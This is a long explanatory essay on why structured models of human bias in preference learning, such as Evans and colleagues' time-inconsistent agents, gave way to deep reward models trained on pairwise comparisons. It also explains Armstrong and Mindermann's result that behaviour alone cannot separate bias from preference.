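# Why models of human bias gave way to deep reward models

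## Two ways to learn what people want

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do, say or choose. Engineers need it when a machine has to act for someone who cannot write down exactly what a good result would be. Its central difficulty is that predicting people well does not guarantee an understanding of their values, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) argued in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their example is someone who smokes every day but regrets the habit and wishes to quit. A program that treats each cigarette as evidence that the person wants to smoke can predict the smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what the person values.

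Evans, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his co-authors at Stanford addressed the problem by writing human failings into the model. Their program computes which combination of wants and failings, such as false beliefs or giving in to temptation, best explains what a person did. In 2017 a group from the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind instead showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which clip was better, and trained a neural network to predict the answers. This second method, which includes almost no account of how people go wrong, was later used to turn language models into assistants.

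### Rewards, planners and noise

A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or output, with higher numbers for those the person is modelled as wanting more. Some authors use "utility function" to mean much the same thing. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

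Inferring what people want from what they do requires some view of how wants turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner. It is the procedure, including any biases, that takes a person's reward function and situation and produces their actions. A smoker, for example, could plausibly have a reward function in which health outweighs cigarettes, and a planner that gives far too much weight to the next five minutes.

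Most work on IRL assumes a much simpler planner, the softmax choice rule. If option $a$ has value $U(a)$ to the person, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. The parameter $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely and the choices carry no information about wants. As $\beta$ goes to infinity the person always takes the best option. In between, better options are more likely: with two options whose values differ by 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$. Another name for the rule is Boltzmann rationality.

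The softmax rule allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows, but the smoker's mistake is systematic and frequent. A structured bias model replaces or supplements the rule with a planner that departs from rationality in specified ways. The best-known departure is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward at delay $d$ by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ measures impatience. With $k = 1$ and delays measured in days, a person offered \$100 now or \$110 tomorrow values the larger sum at \$55 and takes the \$100. If the choice is instead between \$100 after 30 days and \$110 after 31, the person values them at about \$3.23 and \$3.44 and prefers to wait for the \$110, but switches to the \$100 when day 30 arrives.

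An invented example shows how the choice of planner can change what we infer a person wants. Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker 4 units of pleasure now and takes away 10 units of health after a delay of 9, with $k$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1. Discounting reduces the health loss to $10/(1+9) = 1$, so at the moment of choice smoking is 3 units better than abstaining, and the softmax rule gives a 95% chance of lighting up. Without the discounting, smoking is 6 units worse than abstaining. A plain softmax model fitted to the same person reproduces the 95% exactly by setting the value of smoking 3 units above that of abstaining. Both models make the same predictions about this choice, but the first implies that the person would rather not smoke, while the second implies that they want to.

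This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not single out one answer. Observing a thousand more days of smoking would not show which of the two models is right, though observing other behaviour, such as paying someone to hide the cigarettes, might help. Some failures of identifiability are harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann note that adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the best behaviour. The smoker's case is worse because the two models lead to opposite recommendations.

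Misspecification is a different problem, in which the process that produced the data lies outside the family of models under consideration. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and starts on the last possible day. They fit a model in which Alice is rational apart from softmax noise. After six days of delay, the model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does the work, the estimate of how much she cares jumps back to roughly where it began, because only heavy noise can account for the whole sequence. A second model, fitted to the same data, allows for hyperbolic discounting and so can describe someone like Alice. It never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

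### One likelihood, filled in two ways

Biased-agent models and neural networks trained on comparisons look like different kinds of object. Underneath, they share a form. Each needs a likelihood, the probability of a human response given a reward function, and Bayes' rule then turns responses into evidence about rewards:

$$P(R \mid \text{response}) \propto P(\text{response} \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how widely this form applies. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, each corresponding to something the machine might do. In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the courses of action the person could have demonstrated. Someone who reaches for a robot's off switch is choosing between stopping it and letting it carry on. In every case, the softmax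 rule gives the probability of the person's choice. Researchers still use this approach. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same softmax likelihood to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch.

Armstrong and Mindermann's notation shows where human error enters. Spread the likelihood over the possible planners $p$:

$$P(\text{response} \mid R) = \sum_p P(\text{response} \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

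Computing the right-hand side requires a probability for each planner. Every method of learning rewards from people assumes such probabilities, even if only by default.

Evans and colleagues modeled human bias in detail. Their planners vary in what the agent believes, how steeply it discounts, how noisy its choices are and whether it foresees its own lapses. The reward model is smaller, with a few numbers for how much the agent likes each place where it might eat. The program does exact inference, computing the posterior probability of every combination of these values on a grid without sampling.

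Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, put nearly everything on the other side. Their planner is one line long. If the reward network gives two clips total scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

This is the softmax rule with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It is related to the Elo rating in chess, which uses the gap between two players' points to estimate who will win. Training adjusts the network until its scores predict the recorded answers. The trained network is a deep reward model. It predicts which of two outputs a person prefers, and its score then serves as the reward. The judge is the person whose comparisons train the model.

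The group made one allowance for human error, a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because they reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the answer is. They acknowledged in a footnote that their rule treats the judge as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that inferring the judge's discount function would also have been reasonable. The clips lasted only one or two seconds, so this omission can hardly have mattered.

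Five years later the imbalance was even larger. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model with six billion parameters under the same two-option rule, using a loss function with no adjustable quantity to describe the judge. Doubling $\beta$ and halving all the rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, so fixing $\beta$ does no harm as long as judges are equally reliable on every question. It becomes a problem when they are reliable on some questions and systematically wrong on others.

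The full Bayesian calculation is often intractable, as Jeon and colleagues observe, so researchers approximate it or look for the single reward function that makes the data most probable. More recently, they have used neural networks to look for that function, which suits a model whose complexity lies in the reward.

### From 2015 to 2022

The change took a little over six years.

- **December 2015:** Evans and colleagues released their model of biased agents.
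- **June 2017:** Christiano and colleagues trained deep networks on human comparisons in video games and simulated robotics.
- **December 2017:** Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both a planner and a reward function.
- **June 2019:** Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data and reported mixed findings.
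- **March 2022:** Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons to turn the language model GPT-3 into a system that follows instructions.

The first programme on this list was small. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, reports a recommended grant of \$227,212 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of new technology. The project planned to test its algorithms on real-world data and investigate whether such methods could let an AI learn all human values. Evans and his co-authors described their paper as a first step and named more realistic domains as a priority for the next step.

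The last method on the list is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgements. Its aims were narrower in one respect. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as judges, and write that their procedure fits the stated preferences of those judges and the researchers rather than any broader notion of human values.

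### What it means to say that bias models lost

Fewer researchers work on structured bias models than on deep reward models, and almost no deployed system contains one. The best evidence is the field's current defaults. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry as the most common assumption in reward modelling. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still under revision in September 2026, describes RLHF as the dominant way to fit language models to human preferences, but as only one part of post-training, the work that makes a raw language model useful. Newer stages of post-training reward answers that a program can check, so they need no model of a judge.

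Bias models did not become standard within IRL either, although they began there. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, IRL work usually assumes that people behave optimally, follow the softmax rule, or follow a closely related rule that maximises causal entropy. The paper notes that real human behaviour is much more complicated than any of these.

None of this refutes the older programme. That would require showing that a sound model of human bias accounts for what people want no better than a one-line rule does. The one-line rule also has known faults. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences can run in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single score can represent, and that judges differ in ways that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal. Researchers also still take up the original question. Horter, Markham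 and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that standard practice holds $\beta$ constant, as though all human error were uniform noise. They use a language model to estimate how likely each judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lower $\beta$ where the estimate is high. This planner is far cruder than the 2015 one, but it goes in the same place in the formula.

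There are five plausible explanations for why the field made so little use of models of human bias, and more than one may be true. The first is that the problem can't be solved as researchers posed it, because observing behaviour isn't enough to separate bias from preference. Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, argues elsewhere that even a complete table of what a person would do in every situation wouldn't settle what the person wants. The second is that exact inference over biased planners works on small grids but takes too much computation on larger problems. The third is that comparisons worked, teaching machines complex behaviour with about an hour of a person's time. The fourth is that the task changed from inferring what people want from their everyday behaviour to producing text that a judge would approve. The fifth is that language models learned enough about people from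 their training text that nobody had to program that knowledge in. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues for this explanation by comparing GPT-4 with a 2016 warning that extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy.

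## What the models of biased agents could infer

The case for modelling bias starts from what a machine needs to know to help someone. In the slides for their conference talk, Evans and colleagues describe a person's reward function as an enduring cause of behaviour, and a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) as a contingent effect. If the smoker moves somewhere without tobacco shops, their behaviour changes, but they may still want the same things. The slides also give a reason for watching people instead of asking them. People act on preferences they could not report in numbers, such as those behind skilled driving or a detailed holiday plan.

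Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan sharpen the smoking example in their online book, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*. Their smoker, Fred, has tried to quit several times and still wants to. He knows the health effects and has learned from experience what the cravings are like, so false beliefs explain little of what he does. A craving changes what he wants at that moment, but it gives him no new evidence that would justify even a temporary belief that smoking is worthwhile.

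Random noise doesn't explain this behavior any better. If Fred prefers not to smoke, a softmax model can account for frequent smoking only by treating his choices as very noisy, and even then it predicts that he smokes at most about half the time. The same noise would make all his other choices erratic too. Real people can make consistent mistakes in one part of life without being erratic in the rest, so Evans and his co-authors wanted to model each kind of error separately.

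### From wants to actions

The main bias in the 2015 paper is time inconsistency, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them. Hyperbolic discounting produces it, as in the earlier choice between \$100 and \$110 a day later. With $k = 1$, both options have a discounted value of \$10 when the \$100 is nine days away. So someone who plans 30 days ahead to wait for the \$110 will switch to the \$100 after three weeks, although the offer has not changed.

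Exponential discounting, the standard alternative, multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction for each day of delay. The \$110 always comes one day after the \$100, so the ratio between their values stays the same and the agent never switches its preference. The hyperbolic curve is steep for short delays and nearly flat for long ones, so waiting an extra day greatly lowers the value of a reward available today but hardly affects one that is a month away.

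To turn this curve into behaviour, Evans and colleagues start with an agent that has no biases apart from softmax noise. In state $s$ it draws its action from a distribution $C(s)$, which is the softmax rule applied to the expected utility $EU_s[a]$ of each action $a$. Expected utility has two parts, the utility the agent gets straight away and the utility it expects from everything that follows:

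$$EU_s[a] = U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s'}[a']\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the agent's next action. The definition is recursive because, to evaluate a step, the agent has to predict its own next choice, which depends on the choice after that, and so on until the episode ends.

The biased agent needs one more quantity, the delay $d$, which counts how many steps into the future the agent is looking:

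$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

An agent deciding what to do now sets the delay $d$ to 0. Each imagined step adds 1 to $d$, so the agent values an imagined reward less the further off it is.

The equation doesn't specify how the agent predicts its next action $a'$. Economists had already distinguished two possibilities. A Naive agent assumes that its future self will weigh things as it does now, so it predicts each future choice using the delay as seen from the present, $C(s', d+1)$. A Sophisticated agent knows that its future self will treat that moment as the present, so it predicts the choice with the delay reset to zero, $C(s', 0)$. Since every real choice is made at delay zero, only the Sophisticated agent predicts its own behaviour correctly. The two agents can act differently even if they have the same wants and discount rate.

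### Alice and Beth at the donut store

The paper's main example takes place on a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice, who is Naive, sets out for the cafe by the shortest route, which passes one of the donut stores. When she gets close to the store, she turns off and eats there. An unbiased agent would not plan this route, because one that wanted donuts would have gone to the branch nearer the starting point, and one that wanted the cafe would have kept walking. Beth, who is Sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the donut store and reaches the cafe.

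Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and a second utility one step later, so the model can represent food that is pleasant now and regrettable soon after. In an invented example with $k = 1$ and no noise, a donut is worth 10 on arrival and $-8$ a step later, for a total of 2. The cafe is worth 4 on arrival and 5 a step later, for a total of 9.

| Standing at | Option | Steps away | Discounted value |
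|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nearer donut store | 3 | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 |
| Start | Donut store on the route | 4 | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 |
| Start | Cafe by the short route | 6 | 4/7 + 5/8 = 1.20 |
| Start | Cafe by the detour | 8 | 4/9 + 5/10 = 0.94 |
| Beside the donut store | Donut store on the route | 1 | 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.33 |
| Beside the donut store | Cafe | 3 | 4/4 + 5/5 = 2.00 |

At the start, Alice values the cafe by the short route most, at 1.20, and expects to go there. Three steps later, she values the donut at 2.33 and the cafe at 2.00, so she goes for the donut. Beth predicts that she would do the same if she took the short route, and at the start she values that donut at only 0.67. She values the detour at 0.94, slightly more than going straight to the nearer donut store, so she takes the detour.

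If there were no detour, Beth would foresee giving in to temptation and go directly to the nearer donut store, unless she valued the cafe enough to be sure of resisting. In this example, raising the cafe's later benefit from 5 to 7 would be enough, because the cafe would then be worth 2.40 to her when she stood beside the donut store.

### Reading wants off a route

The calculation so far derives an agent's actions from what it wants. Evans and his co-authors wanted to do the reverse, starting with a route and inferring which agents might have taken it.

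With the invented numbers, a single route narrows down how much Alice values the cafe. If she is Naive and everything except the cafe's later benefit is fixed, she would head for the cafe only if that benefit were above about 2.6, and give in to the donut only if it were below about 6.7. An observer who sees her do both can conclude that she values the cafe more than donuts, but not by a huge margin. The paper's program gives a similar result. When both donut stores are identical and Alice knows the area, the two main explanations left in the posterior are very high noise and a Naive agent who moderately prefers the cafe.

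People also make choices that look odd because they do not know something. The full model therefore gives the agent a belief, which assigns a probability $p(s)$ to each possible state of the world. This belief may be wrong, but the agent updates it correctly, by Bayes' rule, after each observation. The agent then averages expected utility over the states it considers possible, taking into account what it might learn later.

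An agent in this model is a list of five items:

$$\theta = (p(s),\, U,\, Y,\, k,\, \beta)$$

These are its initial beliefs, its utilities, its type, its discount rate and its noise. The type $Y$ records whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it is Naive or Sophisticated. Given a sequence of actions $a_{0:T}$, the posterior is

$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

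In the prior, the five items are independent, and each is uniformly distributed over a bounded range. Evans and his co-authors wrote the agents in WebPPL, a programming language that performs Bayesian inference on any simulation written in it. They could therefore add a bias by editing a short program, without deriving a new inference algorithm. Exact inference over the grid was feasible because the examples were tiny.

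A joint posterior shows how conclusions about what an agent wants depend on what else we infer about the agent. Suppose the Noodle Shop lies on Beth's long route and is closed. She may have taken that route to avoid donuts, or because she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed. If she was confident that the shop was open, a strong liking for noodles best explains her route. If she already thought it was closed, the route is equally probable whether she loves noodles or hates them.

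Estimates of Beth's wants and her impatience are linked in the same way. If she cares little for the cafe, no discount rate explains her route well, because she would have gone to the nearer donut store. If she cares for the cafe very much and discounts only a little, she didn't need the detour, because she could have walked past the donuts without giving in. Her route is most probable when the cafe's appeal and her discounting are in balance. A plain softmax model cannot represent any of this, since it can explain a detour only by assuming that she strayed at random or likes walking.

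### Comparing the program with people

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people interpret the same routes in the same way. Kumar reports that the team recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. For Alice's route, these were that the donut tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts and that the cafe was too far away. People rated temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. The earlier episodes and the list of explanations made these answers easier to find, although the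 list came from explanations that people had written unprompted in a pilot study.

In the second experiment, participants wrote their own explanations and were no longer shown earlier episodes or told that the agent knew which places were open. Thirty-one people explained Alice's route, now with donut stores that might differ in quality, and 40 explained Beth's, now with the Noodle Shop closed. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other", and matched the first three to settings of the model. For example, a false belief about the Noodle Shop meant that the agent thought there was more than an 85% chance it was open.

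For both routes, the participants and the program agreed on the three highest-scoring categories, but this is a weak test because the only other category was a catch-all. The participants' own words are more persuasive. One wrote of the donut shop that "the temptation was too much to fight", and another guessed that the agent had been heading for noodles and settled for the cafe after finding the shop closed. But participants gave temptation as an explanation less often than false belief or simple preference, and the program also ranked it lower. As in the worked example, a Naive agent takes Alice's route only if its utilities fall within a fairly narrow range, so temptation makes the route less probable than an explanation such as liking the second donut store better does.

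The third experiment tested the paper's claim that an agent can choose one thing more often and still prefer another. Fifty people saw three episodes in which the same agent ate at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once. The cafe episode was Beth's detour, and in one of the donut episodes a road was closed. The full model assigns a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to a preference for the cafe, and a higher probability when the prior allows less noise. Of the participants, 54% (reported 95% interval ±7 points) also said that the agent preferred the cafe. The model without time inconsistency has to treat the detour as noise, so it infers a preference for donuts, as would an observer who counted choices.

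The paper describes this as a majority agreeing with the model, but the interval runs from 47% to 61%, which includes an even split. The interval also looks too narrow. If each of the 50 people gave one answer, 54% means 27 people, and the usual margin would be about 14 points. Fifty coin tosses produce 27 or more heads about a third of the time. The closeness of 54% and 0.59 doesn't mean much either, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. If every participant had held the model's exact beliefs and named the likelier preference, all 50 would have chosen the cafe.

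The result is still evidence that people do not infer preferences just by counting choices. If they did, nearly all of them should have said donuts, and about half did not. But the experiment is too small to show that most people's judgements match the model's.

Agreement with people is also limited evidence for the models. According to Kumar, the team treated human judgement as a "gold standard" because preference-learning algorithms were still primitive. This is reasonable for everyday scenes like these, which people have plenty of practice judging. But participants were judging an invented figure on a grid, and a model built on the same ideas about temptation would agree with them even if those ideas were wrong about real diners. The plan for the wider project included a harder test, comparing the algorithms' inferences with people's judgements about their own preferences. The 2015 paper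 contains no such comparison, and its conclusion lists alternatives to human intuition as a priority for later work.

### A task left until the last day

An example from Steinhardt and Evans shows more clearly what goes wrong when a model leaves out a bias. It concerns a procrastinator, also called Alice but not the Alice at the donut store. Working lowers her utility by 1 on the day she does it, and finishing brings a later reward $R$, which the program has to infer. Each day of waiting slightly reduces the reward. A rational agent works on the first day if she cares enough about the reward, and otherwise never works. Alice waits until the ninth and last day.

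Naive discounting explains her behavior. Suppose that $R = 4$ and $k = 2$, that the reward arrives one day after the work, and that the small cost of waiting is negligible. Working today is worth $-1 + 4/3 = 0.33$ to her. Working tomorrow is worth more, at $-1/3 + 4/5 = 0.47$, so she waits, expecting to work the next day. The following morning she faces the same comparison and waits again. On the last day she can't delay any longer, so she works, because 0.33 is better than nothing. A Sophisticated agent with the same wants and the same impatience would foresee these delays and finish by the third day.

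Code in the online book for a version of this problem shows why the "optimal" model, with softmax noise only, diverges from the "possibly discounting" model, which also allows for Naive discounting. Both begin with eight equally likely values for $R$, from 0.5 to 8, and only the lowest is smaller than the cost of the work. As the days pass, the optimal model shifts almost all its probability to that lowest value, because a fairly rational agent with a higher $R$ would have started by now. With two days left, it predicts that Alice will do the job at the last minute with a probability of only 0.005.

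The possibly discounting model gives a probability of about 0.2. It is no higher because Alice might be an unbiased agent who does not care, or might discount so steeply that the work would not seem worth doing even on the last day. The estimate is cautious, but people who have worked with others would find it more believable than 0.005.

Once Alice does the work and the optimal model explains her behaviour as heavy noise, its estimate of $R$ returns towards the average of the starting values, about 4.4, because the actions of a nearly random agent reveal almost nothing about what she wants. This is a reasonable estimate of how much she cares, but the model describes her behaviour very badly, since it implies that she will choose almost at random each day whether to do her next task and so will probably finish early. The possibly discounting model also raises its estimate of $R$, but its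 estimate of her noise barely changes, so it can predict that she will care about the next deadline and leave that work late as well.

The example is a demonstration and not an experiment, because Steinhardt and Evans chose a sequence of actions that a Naive discounter would produce.

### Agents who look only a few steps ahead

The group modelled hyperbolic discounting first and soon added other biases. A workshop paper from autumn 2015, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, applied the same framework to people who plan badly because good planning is hard. Kumar describes agents that sample a few possible futures instead of working through them all, and agents that are "greedy" or "myopic". Some of these plan as though time will run out after a few steps. Others undervalue information, so they stick with what they know even when trying something new would pay off later.

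The online book has a simple case of the first kind. An agent chooses repeatedly between a box that always contains chocolate and another that contains either champagne every time or nothing every time. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance of champagne, which is worth 20 to it, and takes the chocolate. If the agent will choose only once, the second box is worth $0.3 \times 20 = 6$ on average, so the observer learns that chocolate is worth more than 6.

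If there are $n$ choices to come, an optimal agent should be more curious, because a lucky discovery would pay off every time afterwards. Trying the second box once and then keeping whichever is better has an expected value of $0.3 \times 20n + 0.7(n-1)c$, where $c$ is the value of chocolate. Sticking with chocolate gives $nc$. The agent should therefore stick only if

$$c > \frac{6n}{0.3n + 0.7}$$

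With ten choices to come, the threshold is about 16.2. If we assume the agent plans optimally, we must infer that it likes chocolate almost as much as champagne. But an agent that looks only one step ahead would stay with chocolate at any value above 6, so a model that allows for short-sightedness can explain the lack of curiosity without raising the value of chocolate so much.

Such mistakes have no upper limit. If the chance of champagne falls from 30% to 1%, the short-sighted agent stays with chocolate worth anything more than 0.2. Over a long enough series of choices, the optimal model would still require chocolate to be worth nearly 20, an overestimate by a factor of almost a hundred. Evans claims more generally, in the later slides *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, that standard IRL applied to biased agents can be arbitrarily wrong in some simple, everyday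 decision problems, including procrastination, temptation and choosing whether to explore, while a modified version recovers the true preferences.

The team began the online book in spring 2016, partly to spread these methods. Their papers were too short to explain the approach properly, and they wanted to reach people who knew mathematics and programming but not AI. Readers could run the models in each chapter and change the biases. The examples remained small, involving a few restaurants, a deadline, or a pair of boxes.

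A later paper, *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, 2024), estimates how much planning a person does along with the person's goals. The method matched or outperformed softmax models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant and predicting human moves in chess. The estimated planning budgets also correlated with chess players' skill, which is some independent evidence that they measure a real limit on people's thinking. These results are better support for modelling human error than the donut experiments could provide, because they include tests on human behaviour.

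## Why behaviour alone does not separate bias from preference

The program had only a few possible explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes, because Evans and his co-authors had listed in advance the failings an agent might have. Nobody has such a list for real people. Davey (2018) reports an example from Evans in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*. A person promises to clean the house, but then a friend invites them to a party and they can't resist. They may have given in to temptation, or they may value living for the moment. Evans thought that telling biases from values was difficult or even impossible in general.

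If he was right, the people modelling bias faced an obstacle that faster computers and more data could not remove, which would be a good reason to give up.

Christiano's 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, sets aside practical obstacles by assuming unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open. A machine that follows the table will do exactly what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better, it needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano called this error model "the main affair". Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that can't help here because the table already predicts the person's behaviour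 perfectly.

Christiano also doubted that describing human imperfections would be any easier than describing human behaviour in full. Our decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and nobody wants "reproductive success" as the account of what a person values. He made an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple error model is about right. He did not expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company.

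### One policy, four people

A planner $p$ turns a reward function $R$ into a policy, and the two are compatible with a person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even an observer who knows $\pi$ completely can find a compatible planner for any reward function. This holds for every policy, because the observer can always choose the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

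In an invented version of the party example, a person can clean or watch television on a quiet evening, and they clean. On an evening with an invitation, they can clean or go to the party, and they go. At least four pairs of planner and reward function produce this policy, so the behaviour alone can't show which pair is correct.

| Planner | Quiet: clean | Quiet: television | Invited: clean | Invited: party |
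|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent: cleans when it is quiet and parties when invited, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tempted: takes the highest reward, but always accepts invitations | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A machine that assumed a rational planner would help the person get to the party. If it assumed the anti-rational planner, it would try to stop them from partying, and from cleaning on quiet evenings. If it assumed the indifferent planner, it would have no reason to do anything, and if it assumed the tempted one, it would help them decline the invitation. Most of us would consider only the rational and tempted readings, but all four fit the behaviour perfectly.

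Watching the agent for longer does not help, because the observer already knows its whole policy. The problem is also worse than the familiar ambiguities of IRL. An observer who knows that an agent is rational can resolve much of the doubt about its rewards by seeing how it acts in a wide enough range of environments. This does not work when the agent's rationality is unknown, because the same four kinds of planner can also explain its behaviour in each new environment.

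Nor can the machine simply play safe. Define the regret of a policy as the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function, $\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R$. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards, which shows that for any policy $\pi$ the machine might follow,

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

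Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function it cannot rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann see the whole result as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that a preference for simple hypotheses does not eliminate the indifferent planner, even though that planner looks contrived. A theorem of this kind is normally not a concern, because although any finite set of data fits infinitely many hypotheses, scientists get by with preferring the simple ones.

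They measure the complexity $K$ of an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Take any pair $(p, R)$ compatible with the policy, including the true one. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy:

$$K(\pi) \leq K(p,R) + c_1$$

The indifferent planner, which we can write $p_\pi$, needs little more than the policy itself. Pairing it with a reward of zero everywhere gives

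$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(\pi) + c_2 \leq K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

If both constants are small, no compatible pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the pair in which the person wants nothing. For the same reason, none can be much simpler than the pair with a rational planner and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, or the pair with an anti-rational planner and the negative of that reward.

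A similar argument applies to the sensible explanation. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then acts as $p$ would. If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, and describing the second pair takes only a couple of extra minus signs. A preference for simpler explanations therefore cannot reliably distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

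Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give arguments for this but no proof. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full description of a person's planner must include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must also specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that a person may change their mind about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. These judgements cannot be derived from the policy, so each one makes the program longer. If they added only 100 bits, a prior that halves the probability for every extra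 bit would make the degenerate pairs about $10^{30}$ times more likely.

One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest possible code. Armstrong and Mindermann have to restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign take little code, but "reasonable" has no settled definition. The bounds also hold only up to a constant. A gap of ten bits would count as small, but it would make one pair about a thousand times as probable as the other. The proof shows only that simplicity does not ensure that the gap favours the true pair, not that a want and its opposite are equally likely.

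Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help separate bias from preference. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent planner is still among the simplest when a program's running time counts as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, as some people suggested to them, would exclude the pairs above, but one could still construct others by dividing the states into two groups and using the indifferent planner in one and the rational planner in the other. The complexity could then be split between planner and reward function in any proportion.

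### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, meaning claims about the reward function or the planner that behaviour cannot confirm, such as the claim that people are more often trying to get what they want than to avoid it. They hope that, given a few of these assumptions, the rest could be learned from data.

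Steinhardt and Evans mention that we might assume a decision is closer to people's true values when they spend more time and effort on it, perhaps by consulting experts or trying the options out. A machine could then learn values by predicting what people would choose after reflection. The assumption may well be good, but someone who thinks that people are most themselves when they act on impulse would reject it, and no record of behaviour would prove them wrong.

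Another possibility is to look inside the person. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a third Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and Alice is rational in both cases.

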